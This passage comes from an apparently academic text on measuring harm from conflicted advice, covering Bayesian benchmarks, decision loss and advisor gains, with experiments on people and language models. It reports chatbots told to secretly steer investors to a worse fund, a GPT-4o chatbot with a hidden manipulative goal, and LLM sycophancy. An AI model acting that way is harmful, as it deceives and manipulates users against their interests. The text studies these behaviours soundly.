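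Hullman and colleagues list several ways a loss can arise even when participants have all the information. Participants may hold a different prior from the researcher's, misread the signal, update incorrectly, or choose badly given what they believe. They may also have misunderstood the instructions. An advice experiment can check some of this by asking participants for their prior before the advice and, afterwards, how often they think the advisor recommends bad products. Someone who was told that q is 0.5 but believes it is 1/6, and who reports 0.8, has updated correctly from a wrong belief about the advisor.

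These checks are easier when the receiver is a language model, because the researcher can put everything into the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) prompts a model acting as an experimenter with a prior and experimental data, then compares the model's probabilities with the exact Bayesian posterior.

### Why Bayesian beliefs average out to the prior

Some tests don't require the researcher to know q. They rely on the fact that a Bayesian receiver's beliefs after the advice average out to the belief before it. With q at 0.5, a calibrated receiver hears "buy" 70% of the time and then believes 0.57. The other 30% of the time they hear "don't buy" and believe 0, because this advisor never says "don't buy" about a good product. The average belief is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0, which is 0.4, the same as before the advice.

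The same is true for any q. The belief after each message is the share of good products among those that get that message. Multiplying each share by how often the message occurs and adding up the results simply counts all the good products again:

P(buy) × P(good | buy) + P(don't buy) × P(good | don't buy) = P(good)

An advisor therefore can't make receivers more optimistic on average if they know how it chooses its messages. The more often it recommends buying, the less each recommendation should raise their belief. If receivers report 0.8 after "buy" and 0 after "don't buy", and 70% of them hear "buy", their average belief is 0.56, which is 0.16 above the prior of 0.4. A researcher can tell from this excess that something went wrong, without knowing how the advisor chose its messages.

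The test can miss errors. A receiver who ignores an informative advisor and always says 0.4 passes it, and so does one whose mistakes after the two messages cancel out. It can also indicate an error where there is none, if the average leaves out some of the advisors receivers might have met. Suppose participants have good reason to think that half of advisors are honest, but the researcher pairs all of them with an advisor who always says "buy". Participants who update correctly will then report 0.57 on average, well above the prior of 0.4.

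*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the averaging property to test language models. A martingale is a quantity whose expected change is zero, so if a belief is one, its starting value should not predict which way it moves. The test fits a line to belief shifts plotted against starting beliefs. A positive slope means that higher starting beliefs tended to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

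*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents and warns that noise in the reported beliefs can bias it. If a model's first report is too high by chance, the shift that follows will tend to look too low. Noise alone can therefore produce a negative slope, which looks like overreaction. People's answers are noisy too, so the same problem would affect experiments with human receivers.

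Another test varies the order of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in any order, provided that the order itself conveys no information. Cheng and colleagues presented the evidence from each trial with the most incriminating parts either first or last. The order affected verdicts in every model they tested, even when they prompted the model to follow Bayes' rule. An advisor who can't lie about the facts might therefore still gain by choosing the order in which to present them.

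### Advisors that exaggerate predictably

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference for the language-model advisors that Hasani Balyani and colleagues studied. These advisors mostly reported the state plus their own bias. Four of the eight models were reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The experiment used five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12 and 200 values of the state in each condition.

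With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Prompts that told the models to maximize their own payoff gave much the same results as prompts that stressed honesty.

The researchers measured how informative the messages were on a scale from 0, where a message gives no information about the state, to 1, where it reveals the state completely. Their averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

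| Bias b | Models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

As the theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias grew, but they conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. A calibrated receiver can subtract the bias and use nearly all of this information. The researchers used a statistical decoder as the calibrated receiver. They trained it on four fifths of the messages in each condition, then used it to estimate the states behind the rest.

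Suppose an advisor adds their bias of 0.12 to the state of 0.30 and reports 0.42. A calibrated receiver subtracts the bias and estimates 0.30, while a literal receiver estimates 0.42. An equilibrium receiver expects to learn only whether the state is above 0.26, and if they take the number to mean "high", they estimate 0.63. The literal receiver therefore looks too trusting by 0.12 when compared with the calibrated receiver, but 0.21 too low when compared with the equilibrium receiver, as if they had resisted an advisor who wanted a higher action. For advisors who report the state plus their bias, the equilibrium is the wrong standard for measuring harm.

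The reasoning models could describe the equilibrium better than their usual behavior suggests. When the researchers told them how many intervals it has, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the intervals rather than worked them out, since the formula is standard and probably in their training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly named the true ones anyway, in 9% to 35% of messages.

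The researchers nearly missed this result because of an error in their decoder. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states, which worked as long as the messages were plain numbers. After the hint about intervals, some messages named an interval, such as "Interval 7", which the decoder read as 7, and others gave a range, such as 0.51 to 0.74, which it read as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but their informativeness measured with this decoder was only 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the figure rose to 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium level. They also checked the text of the messages against the correct intervals without using a decoder.

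The same mistake could distort a measurement of harm. If the decoder misses the information in the messages, the benchmark will count informative advice as worthless, and a receiver who understood the advice perfectly will look credulous. A decoder can also set too high a standard. This one was trained on 160 messages, each labeled with the true state, and few people get that much feedback on one advisor.

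### A benchmark from the receiver's own answers

For many questions, nobody knows the true prior or likelihoods. Researchers can instead ask the receiver for its own and check whether its final belief follows from them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The receiver is a language model that reads some evidence along with somebody's opinion.

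The researchers ask the model for the probability of an outcome before the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs, and the probability of the evidence if it doesn't. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief that the model ought to hold given these three answers, and compare it with the model's stated belief. If a model in the product example gave 0.4, 1 and 0.5, the calculated belief would be 0.57, and a stated belief of 0.8 would be inconsistent with its own answers.

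BASIL measures coherence rather than accuracy. Suppose a model assumes that the advisor recommends only one in six bad products, and then reports an updated belief of 0.8. BASIL would find no error, because the update is correct given that assumption, even if the advisor recommends every product.

To separate sycophancy from ordinary updating, Atwell and colleagues compared three versions of each question. One contained no opinion, one said that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and one said that the user believed it. Replacing the third person with the user raised the odds the models gave the outcome. When the researchers asked for each probability once, the increase ranged from about 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to more than threefold for Llama 3.2 1B. A similar design could test whether receivers discount conflicted advice by giving them the same message from an advisor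 who earns a commission or from one who doesn't.

The user's agreement pushed models' stated beliefs upward, so sycophancy widened the gap from the benchmark when a belief was already too high but usually narrowed it when the belief was too low. For GPT-4o mini, the typical error rose by 0.10 in the first case and fell by 0.10 in the second. The average over all cases barely changed, so a study that looked only at average error could miss the effect of pressure from the user.

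Another problem is that the benchmark leaves out the user's opinion. That opinion can be real evidence, since a user may well know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so some of what counts as error here may be reasonable. In an advice experiment, the advisor's message is the evidence, so the likelihood questions have to be about how likely this advisor is to say "buy" if the product is good and how likely if it is bad.

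Language models may not give usable answers to such questions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the benchmark is certainty whatever the prior. A model that put the chance of an advisor recommending a bad product at zero would create the same problem.

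The order of the questions also affected the beliefs Claude reported. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, it reported complete certainty in all 210 trials, compared with a median belief of 0.95 when it gave them last. Researchers who build a benchmark this way should therefore ask for the likelihoods in a separate copy of the conversation.

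## Measuring what the receiver loses by the decision

A receiver who overrates a product loses nothing until they act on that belief, and may lose nothing even then. The decision loss measures how much worse off the action leaves them. Both its size and its sign depend on what the action is compared with.

### Full information, honest advice and no advice

In the running example, 40% of products are good. The receiver gains 10 from buying a good one and loses 10 from buying a bad one. A receiver with full information would buy every good product and no bad ones, and gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. Honest advice is worth the same here, because an honest advisor recommends exactly the good products. A receiver with no advice doesn't buy and gets 0.

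If the advisor also recommends a share q of the bad products, a receiver who follows every recommendation gets an average of

0.4 × 10 − 0.6q × 10 = 4 − 6q

| What the receiver does | Average payoff | Compared with honest advice | Compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an honest advisor (q = 0) | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Follows an advisor with q = 0.5 | 1 | −3 | +1 |
| Follows an advisor with q = 1 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
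| Ignores an advisor with q = 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

When q is 0.5, a receiver who follows the advisor does worse by 3 than with honest advice and better by 1 than with no advice. A regulator considering a ban on commissions needs the first figure, because it measures what receivers would gain if the advisor became honest. A receiver deciding whether to see the advisor at all needs the second, which stays positive in this example as long as q is below two thirds.

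A calibrated receiver never does worse on average than with no advice, because they can always ignore the advisor. When q is 1, they ignore the advisor and get 0, which is 4 less than with honest advice, because nobody tells them which products are good. If a receiver believes the same advisor, they buy everything and get −2.

A receiver who isn't credulous can still end up with a payoff below the no-advice level. Suppose again that half the advisors are honest, the other half always say "buy", and the receiver can't tell them apart. Following the advice pays 4 with an honest advisor and −2 with a dishonest one, an average of 1, so following is sensible. Receivers who meet a dishonest advisor still lose 2 on average.

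A receiver can also lose by being too suspicious. One who ignores the advisor with q at 0.5 misses a gain of 1, and one who ignores an honest advisor misses a gain of 4. If researchers count only bad purchases, they will find no harm to a receiver who trusts nobody.

Full information and honest advice are not equivalent when the advisor can be wrong. Suppose the advisor judges products with a test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. An honest advisor would recommend 90% of the good products and 10% of the bad ones, and following the advice would pay 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, compared with 4 under full information. A researcher who compared a conflicted advisor using this test with full information would blame the conflict of interest for a loss of 1 that comes from the test's errors.

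*Regret* is the decision loss measured against the best action given the true state. Buying a bad product has a regret of 10, and so does passing up a good one. The receiver with no advice never buys and so has an average regret of 4, even though this is the best decision they can make. Much of a receiver's regret may therefore come from lacking perfect knowledge and have nothing to do with the advisor.

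### Wrong beliefs that cost nothing

The receiver in the example should buy whenever the probability that the product is good is above 0.5. With q at 0.5, a calibrated receiver who hears "buy" puts that probability at 0.57 and buys. A receiver who takes the advisor at their word puts it at 1 and also buys. The second receiver's belief is off by 0.43, but both make the same purchases and get the same average payoff of 1.

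A much smaller error can cause a large loss. With q at 1, the correct belief after "buy" is 0.4. Someone who believes 0.55 has a belief error of only 0.15, but they buy every product and lose 2 on average, as much as someone who is certain that every product is good. With only two possible actions, an error causes a loss only if it moves the receiver's belief across the threshold of 0.5. That loss grows with the distance between the correct belief and 0.5, because buying and not buying are worth almost the same when the correct belief is near the threshold.

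An error that causes no loss at the current price can still cause one at another price. Suppose the seller raises the price by 2, so that a good product now gains the receiver 8 and a bad one loses 12. With q at 0.5, the calibrated receiver stops buying, because buying a recommended product now loses 0.4 on average. The receiver who is certain continues to buy and takes that loss. Researchers can look for such errors by offering the product at several prices.

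When the action varies smoothly with the belief, even small errors in belief reduce the receiver's payoff. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a receiver who takes an exaggerated report at face value loses b², where b is the advisor's bias. With a bias of 0.12, the loss is 0.0144 each time.

### Expected payoffs and luck

The payoffs so far are averages over many products, but the result of a single purchase depends mostly on luck. A receiver who sensibly follows the advisor when q is 0.5 still gets a bad product 43% of the time, and one who foolishly follows when q is 1 still gets a good product 40% of the time.

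Averaging over participants removes this luck slowly. If 100 receivers each saw one product and followed the advisor with q at 0.5, the standard error of their average payoff would be about 0.8, almost as large as the gain of 1 the researcher wants to detect. In a laboratory, the researcher knows the probabilities and can score each choice by its expected payoff instead. Buying after this advisor's recommendation is worth 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10, or about 1.4, whether or not the product turns out to be good.

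Measuring losses by expected payoff assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk. A cautious person might reasonably refuse a gamble that wins 10 with probability 0.57 and loses 10 otherwise. A researcher who scored this refusal as a loss of 1.4 would mistake caution for distrust of the advisor.

### Brokers compared with two alternatives

Outside the laboratory, researchers also have to work out what people would have done without advice. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Until late 2007, new members could choose a provider whose brokers recommended investments face to face. Some funds paid the brokers higher commissions than others, which created a conflict of interest, and clients put more money into the higher-commission funds.

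Comparing the brokers' clients with members who invested on their own would have been misleading, because the two groups would probably have invested differently even if neither had a broker. People who chose a broker tended to be younger, less well paid and less educated, and few of them worked in economics departments or business schools. Chalmers and Reuter describe an ideal experiment that would withhold advice from a random sample of the people who seek it, but American retirement plans are not allowed to do this.

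From November 2007, new members of the plan could no longer choose the brokers, but they could instead choose a new provider whose default investment was a target-date fund, a single fund that mixes shares and bonds and becomes safer as the member's retirement approaches. The researchers used members' characteristics to predict who would have wanted a broker. Among the quarter of new members with the highest predicted demand, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of the quarter with the lowest.

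For many clients, then, the realistic alternative to a broker was a target-date fund. By that comparison, brokers harmed their clients, who earned lower returns after fees, and less return for the risk they took, than they would have in target-date funds suited to their age. In the 2018 draft of the paper, brokers' fees averaged 0.90% a year and accounted for about half of the shortfall in risk-adjusted returns.

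Before the change, however, the default at the main alternative provider was a money market fund, which is very safe but earns little over a working life. Among people likely to want a broker, Chalmers and Reuter compared those who chose one with those who did not. The portfolios of those with brokers moved more with the stock market. Their beta, the usual measure of this exposure, was 0.20 higher. Shares have historically returned more than cash, so Chalmers and Reuter conclude that brokers could have helped these clients, even while steering them toward funds with higher commissions.

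The evidence that brokers helped is weaker than the evidence that they did harm. It rests on the assumption that people who were likely to want a broker but did not choose one were making a mistake, when some may have been comfortable investing alone. More exposure to shares is also a benefit only on average, and over the short periods covered by the data, good and bad advice can be hard to tell apart. But whether the brokers' conflicted advice was harmful depended on what else the plan offered, since the same brokers, with the same commissions, could plausibly be better than a money market fund and worse than a target-date fund.

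### Two funds, one of which is always worse

The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoids the problems of luck and risk. Participants chose between two funds, one of which was better whatever happened to the market. Economists say that the better fund *dominates* the other. Choosing the dominated fund was a mistake, however cautious or bold the participant was.

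The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to invest in a stock index every period, from 15 to 100 units. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index rose by 30% with probability 0.7 and fell by 10% with probability 0.3.

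The investors then had to choose a fund. Both funds tracked the same index but charged different fees:

| | Order commission, charged every period | Management fee, charged on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

An investor who contributes x units per period to fund A has x − 2 units invested each time and keeps 91% of the final value. In fund B, the investor has x − 6 units invested each time and keeps 97%. Index movements multiply both results by the same number, so they can't change which fund is better. Fund A is better when 0.91(x − 2) is greater than 0.97(x − 6), which is true for contributions up to 66. Fund B is better from 67 upward. The investors fixed their contribution before they saw the fees, so the advice could not affect which fund was right for them.

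Some investors chose alone, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was given their contribution and the fees. A random draw decided which fund the chatbot would promote. The researchers instructed it to steer undecided investors subtly toward that fund and never to reveal that it was committed to one, but they did not suggest any arguments. When they asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials, so the bad advice came from the instructions and not from poor arithmetic.

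Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The share was 87.2% among those advised by a chatbot that promoted the better fund, and 34.4% among those whose chatbot promoted the worse fund. The unadvised group had 300 investors and each chatbot group had about 300. Both differences from the unadvised group are far too large to be due to chance.

These results also allow the comparisons from the running example. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of good choices was 29 percentage points lower than with no advice and 53 points lower than when the chatbot promoted the better fund, which is close to what an honest chatbot would have done. The share was 66 points lower than under full information, when everyone would have chosen correctly.

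The investors hardly noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the advice at 4.08 on average when the chatbot promoted the better fund and at 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of the loss.

### Averaging over both directions

The 29-point fall applies to people who received bad advice. A chatbot with a fixed commercial interest will sometimes promote the right product, just as the advisor in the running example is right about every good product. Greubel and colleagues do not calculate the chatbot's average effect, but it can be derived from their figures. Averaging the 87.2% of investors who chose well after good advice and the 34.4% who did so after bad advice gives 60.8%, only about 3 points below the 63.7% who chose well alone.

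By the same arithmetic, this chatbot would improve choices on average if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. Whether a real advisor does so depends on which products carry commissions. If sellers pay more for promoting expensive funds, the advisor will promote the worse fund more often than if it chose at random.

The small average also hides large effects in opposite directions. The researchers reported the results separately for investors who contributed up to 66, for whom fund A was better, and those who contributed more, for whom fund B was better:

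| Share choosing the better fund | Contributed up to 66 | Contributed 67 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the better fund | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the worse fund | 15.8% | 48.4% |
| Average of the two chatbot results | 45.1% | 71.7% |

A chatbot that promoted a fund at random would have raised the share of good choices by 17 points among the smaller contributors and lowered it by 16 points among the larger ones. These averages are again calculated from the published shares.

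Greubel and colleagues take the results for larger contributors as a sign that biased advice can mislead even people who choose well without advice, and that financial literacy may not protect them. The larger contributors did score somewhat higher on financial literacy, but most unadvised investors in both groups chose fund B, including 72% of those for whom it was the wrong choice. The researchers suggest that people may have simply picked the fund with the lower management fee. If so, many of the larger contributors were right by accident, and the chatbot's advice led them to abandon a rule of thumb rather than a sound judgment. The advice still left them worse off, but the result is weaker evidence about how such advice affects people who understand the problem.

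### The cost of a wrong choice

The share of people who choose the worse fund doesn't measure the decision loss, because it doesn't show how much each mistake cost. The paper doesn't report that cost, but readers can calculate it from the fees and the odds of the index.

If an investor contributes 45 units per period, fund A leaves the equivalent of 0.91 × 43 = 39.13 units per period after fees to grow with the index, and fund B leaves 0.97 × 39 = 37.83. The difference is 1.30 units, or about 3% of the final value. The index grows by 18% per period on average, so one unit invested in each of the six periods becomes about 11.1 units by the end. The expected loss from choosing fund B is therefore 1.30 × 11.1, or about 14.5 units, which is less than 4 pence. The loss ranges from 1.4 pence if the index falls every period to 5.4 pence if it rises every period, so fund B is worse in every case.

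| Contribution per period | Better fund | Expected cost of the wrong fund | As a share of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | 8.6 pence | 26% |
| 45 | A | 3.6 pence | 3.3% |
| 66 | A | 0.1 pence | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | B | 5.6 pence | 2.2% |

An investor who contributed 66 and chose the wrong fund lost almost nothing, but counts as much in the headline results as one who contributed 15. To measure the decision loss properly, the researchers would need to weight each wrong choice by its cost at that investor's contribution. When the main versions of the experiment are pooled, with and without advice, investors chose better the further their contribution was from the threshold, so some of the mistakes probably mattered little.

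All these amounts are small compared with the £4.46 that participants earned on average, and the low stakes may have affected how they behaved. Few people would spend ten minutes checking a chatbot's reasoning to save 4 pence, and people might be more careful with their actual pension. But a real customer may face dozens of funds with less clearly stated fees, and even small differences in annual fees add up over decades. The experiment provides strong evidence that a chatbot can change which product people choose, but little evidence about how much money they would lose in a real market.

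### Disclosure and human advisors

In another version of the experiment, the investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank. A second participant played the bank and earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. The researchers told investors that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, and expected this to make them more skeptical.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it |
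|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot, with disclosure | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Another participant | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Professional financial advisor | 38.4% | 82.2% |

The disclosure made no detectable difference in either direction. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, concludes that disclosing conflicts of interest offered little protection. This is true of the disclosure in the experiment, but it did not tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they could not know whether to discount a recommendation of fund A or one of fund B. A notice that named the fund would have been more useful.

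The study could also have missed a modest effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the estimated benefit of disclosure was 0.8 points with a standard error of 4, so the data are consistent with a true benefit of 8 points. That would offset more than a quarter of the 29-point harm.

Greubel and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on the customer's skepticism. If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it can document a reason specific to the client. This rule would cover the bad advice in their experiment, but not an unsuitable product that has some advantage over the alternatives, as many real products do.

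The human advisors also earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted, and investors knew that a bonus was at stake. Ordinary participants in this role changed people's choices less than the bank's chatbot did, by 10 points when they promoted the better fund and by 14 points when they promoted the worse one. This may be partly because many of them did not understand the problem well themselves.

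Professionals, 200 people who listed their job as financial advisor on the recruitment site, came closer to misleading investors as effectively as the chatbot did. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined. With only about 100 investors in this condition, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The study therefore shows that the chatbot misled people more effectively than amateurs did, but doesn't establish that it outdid professionals.

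The researchers looked for the source of the chatbot's advantage in the transcripts. With both human and chatbot advisors, investors most often sent a single message, and the advisors mostly argued from the fees. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in success. GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice, which might have inflated the scores, but ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Investors knew whether their advisor was an AI, so they may also have trusted the label rather than the arguments.

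### A helpful chatbot as the comparison

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used a different comparison. They had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. About half considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision came with a description of an imaginary user's needs and four options. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers treated each participant's highest-rated option as their choice.

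One version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user without bias. Another had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the purchase decisions, 28.3% of cases with the helpful chatbot ended in what the researchers called a negative shift, compared with 61.4% with the hidden goal and 59.6% with the added tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

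Because the control group had a helpful chatbot, the differences between groups measure harm compared with something like honest advice. In the running example, this comparison gives a loss of 3 for the advisor with q at 0.5 and leaves out the gain of 1 over no advice. The manipulative chatbots probably left people worse off than no advice, since only about 5% of purchase decisions moved toward the best option after the conversation. But, as in the study by Shen and colleagues, no group gave both ratings without a conversation in between, so some of the changes may be noise.

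Based on sums of the published categories, people's top choice after the conversation was the best option in about 48% of purchase decisions with the helpful chatbot and about 15% with the chatbot that had a hidden goal. Even people with the helpful chatbot therefore lost substantially compared with choosing under full information.

A deeper difference from the fund experiment is that Sabour and colleagues decided for themselves which options were best. For purchases, they wrote one option to fit the imaginary user's needs and budget. The others were a suspicious product available only by pre-order, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Most people would probably agree with this ranking, although someone might reasonably prefer to pay more for the extra features. The rankings for emotional decisions are more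 debatable. For example, the researchers counted venting as harmful, based on research about which ways of coping are associated with better mental health. That research concerns people in general and can't establish what would be best for a particular person after a particular quarrel.

The definition of a negative shift adds to the uncertainty because it includes moving from one harmful option to another, as well as from the best option to a harmful one. A participant who first preferred the overpriced tracker and then the one with the subscription counts as harmed, even if the subscription would have cost less. Participants also did not stand to lose money, because the products were imaginary and they received about £8 whatever they chose. The top tenth received a small bonus based on the quality of their conversations and finishing on time.

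These results are good evidence that a hidden goal changes what people say they prefer, and that a list of manipulative tactics adds little to that effect. They can't be converted into a decision loss because the options have no payoffs.

*The Illusion of Choice*, a 2026 study, also used a neutral AI system for comparison, but the decisions it tested had known right answers. The system looked up documents before it answered. In the manipulated version, the researchers planted misleading documents among its sources and instructed it to slant its presentation of the evidence. This reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points when people made the decisions and by up to 28 points when AI agents decided on their behalf. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however, so the agents could have made fewer mistakes than the people and still caused larger losses if their mistakes were more serious.

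## Measuring what the advisor gains

The advisor's gain is often much smaller than the receiver's loss. In the running example, a receiver who buys the bad product loses 10 and the advisor earns a commission of 3. Suppose the price is 10, the product is worthless, and the seller spent 4 to make it. The seller keeps 3 after paying the commission, and the remaining 4 of the receiver's loss is *waste*, which nobody gains. The transfer is 3 if the advisor is independent and 6 if they work for the seller, because it then includes the employer's gain.

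Regulators need to know the receiver's loss of 10 to set compensation and the advisor's gain of 3 to set a deterrent penalty. A penalty slightly above 3 per bad sale would make bad recommendations unprofitable if it were certain.

### Commissions in the running example

If receivers follow every recommendation, the advisor's average commission per receiver is 3 × (0.4 + 0.6q).

| | Receiver's payoff | Advisor's commission | Receiver, compared with honest advice | Advisor, compared with honest advice |
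|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advisor, receiver follows | 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.5, receiver follows | 1 | 2.1 | −3 | +0.9 |
| q = 1, receiver believes | −2 | 3 | −6 | +1.8 |
| q = 1, calibrated receiver | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1.2 |

Total commissions overstate the transfer, because even the honest advisor earns 1.2, all from sales that made the receiver better off. When q is 0.5, the receiver gets 3 less than with honest advice and the advisor earns 0.9 more, so the transfer is 30% of the loss. The share is also 30% for the believer when q is 1, because every extra sale costs the receiver 10 and pays the advisor 3.

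A calibrated receiver doesn't buy from the advisor who recommends everything, so there is no transfer. The advisor loses the 1.2 that honesty would have earned. Measuring harm only by the advisor's gains would miss the harm in this case.

The advisor's gain and the receiver's loss also need the same baseline. Compared with no advice, the advisor with q at 0.5 gains 2.1 and the receiver gains 1, so the advisor's gain is not a transfer from the receiver.

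If receivers know q, the advisor does best to keep it just below two thirds, where the recommendations are barely worth following. The commission is then almost 2.4, twice what an honest advisor earns, and the receiver gains almost nothing from the advice. To earn this commission, the advisor must resist recommending the remaining bad products.

### Conflicts that hurt both parties

A similar calculation is possible in Crawford and Sobel's game, where each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that party's ideal action. Suppose the bias b is 0.04. The figures below ignore the top of the scale, where a report of ω + b would exceed 1.

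| | Receiver's loss | Advisor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor reports ω + b, receiver believes it | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Advisor reports ω + b, receiver subtracts b | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Most informative equilibrium | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| No information | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |

A receiver who believes the report gives the advisor exactly the action they want. If the receiver subtracts the bias, the losses swap.

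The equilibrium has four intervals, with lengths of 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. In an interval of length L, the average squared error of the receiver's answer, the midpoint, is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. The receiver's average loss is therefore

(0.01³ + 0.17³ + 0.33³ + 0.49³)/12 = 0.0132

The longest interval accounts for about three quarters of this loss. The advisor loses the same amount from imprecision, plus 0.04², or 0.0016, because the action is on average 0.04 lower than the advisor wanted.

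The believer loses only about an eighth as much as the equilibrium receiver. Taking the report literally is a mistake, but the report is more precise than an equilibrium message. The advisor also has no reason to exaggerate further to a believer, who already takes the action the advisor wants. Believing the advisor is more dangerous in the product example, where the advisor wants a sale however bad the product is.

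If the advisor were honest and the receiver believed them, the payoffs would be the same as when the receiver subtracts the bias. Compared with that outcome, a receiver who believes a biased advisor loses 0.0016 and the advisor gains 0.0016, so the loss is entirely a transfer. In equilibrium, the advisor and receiver each lose 0.0132, so the whole loss is waste. The game is abstract, so treating a unit of payoff as worth the same to both parties is an assumption.

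Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models against a decoder that corrected for the models' bias. At a bias of b = 0.04, the models' median loss was 0.00164, almost exactly b² (0.0016). Playing the equilibrium would have made them worse off. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

### How gains and losses affect lying

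Whether people lie also depends on how much they gain and how much the other person loses. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Gneezy (2005) told one player the payoffs of two options. That player sent a message to a second player, who did not know the payoffs, saying which option would earn the second player more. The second player then chose an option. The table shows how a successful lie changed each player's payoff in each version of the game.

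| Liar's gain | Other player's loss | Loss that nobody gained | Players who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | $9 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | $0 | 52% |

When the other player's loss rose from $1 to $10 and the liar's gain stayed at $1, the share of players who lied fell by about half. When the liar's gain also rose to $10, the share tripled. People considered the harm to the other player as well as their own profit, so the size of a commission is not enough to predict how often a human advisor will mislead. An advisor who never learns what bad advice costs the customer may also lie more readily than one who does.

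Some lies involve no transfer from the receiver to the liar. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) classifies lies by who gains and who loses. An altruistic white lie helps the other person at the liar's expense, and a Pareto white lie helps both. The paper compares these with lies that benefit the liar at the other person's expense, the kind that can produce such a transfer.

A Pareto white lie benefits both the advisor who tells it and the customer who hears it. For example, an advisor might invent a glowing review of a good product to persuade a nervous customer to buy it, so that the customer gains 10 and the advisor gains 3. A researcher who measured harm by counting false statements would still record harm here.

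Many of Erat and Gneezy's participants were reluctant to tell even a Pareto white lie, which benefits both people, while some were willing to tell an altruistic one that cost them a little money and helped the other person a lot. Researchers therefore can't infer what an advisor said from what the advisor stood to earn, and have to record the messages as well as the payoffs.

Laboratory payments can also distort estimates of the transfer. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the researchers paid the human advisors' £2.50 bonus, while the wrong fund cost a typical investor only a few pence. Counting the bonus as a transfer from the investor would make the advisor's gain many times larger than the investor's loss. Adding the two parties' payoffs would also mislead, because bad advice would appear to create more than £2 of value.

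The bonus shows how strong the advisor's incentive was. It may have been unrealistically strong, since Gneezy's results suggest that people lie more when they have a lot to gain and the victim has little to lose. To measure a transfer, researchers could pay the advisor a fixed share of the fees the investor pays. The experimenter also paid both players in Gneezy's game, but in two of the three versions the liar's gain equaled the other player's loss, as it would in a real transfer.

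### Bonds and life insurance

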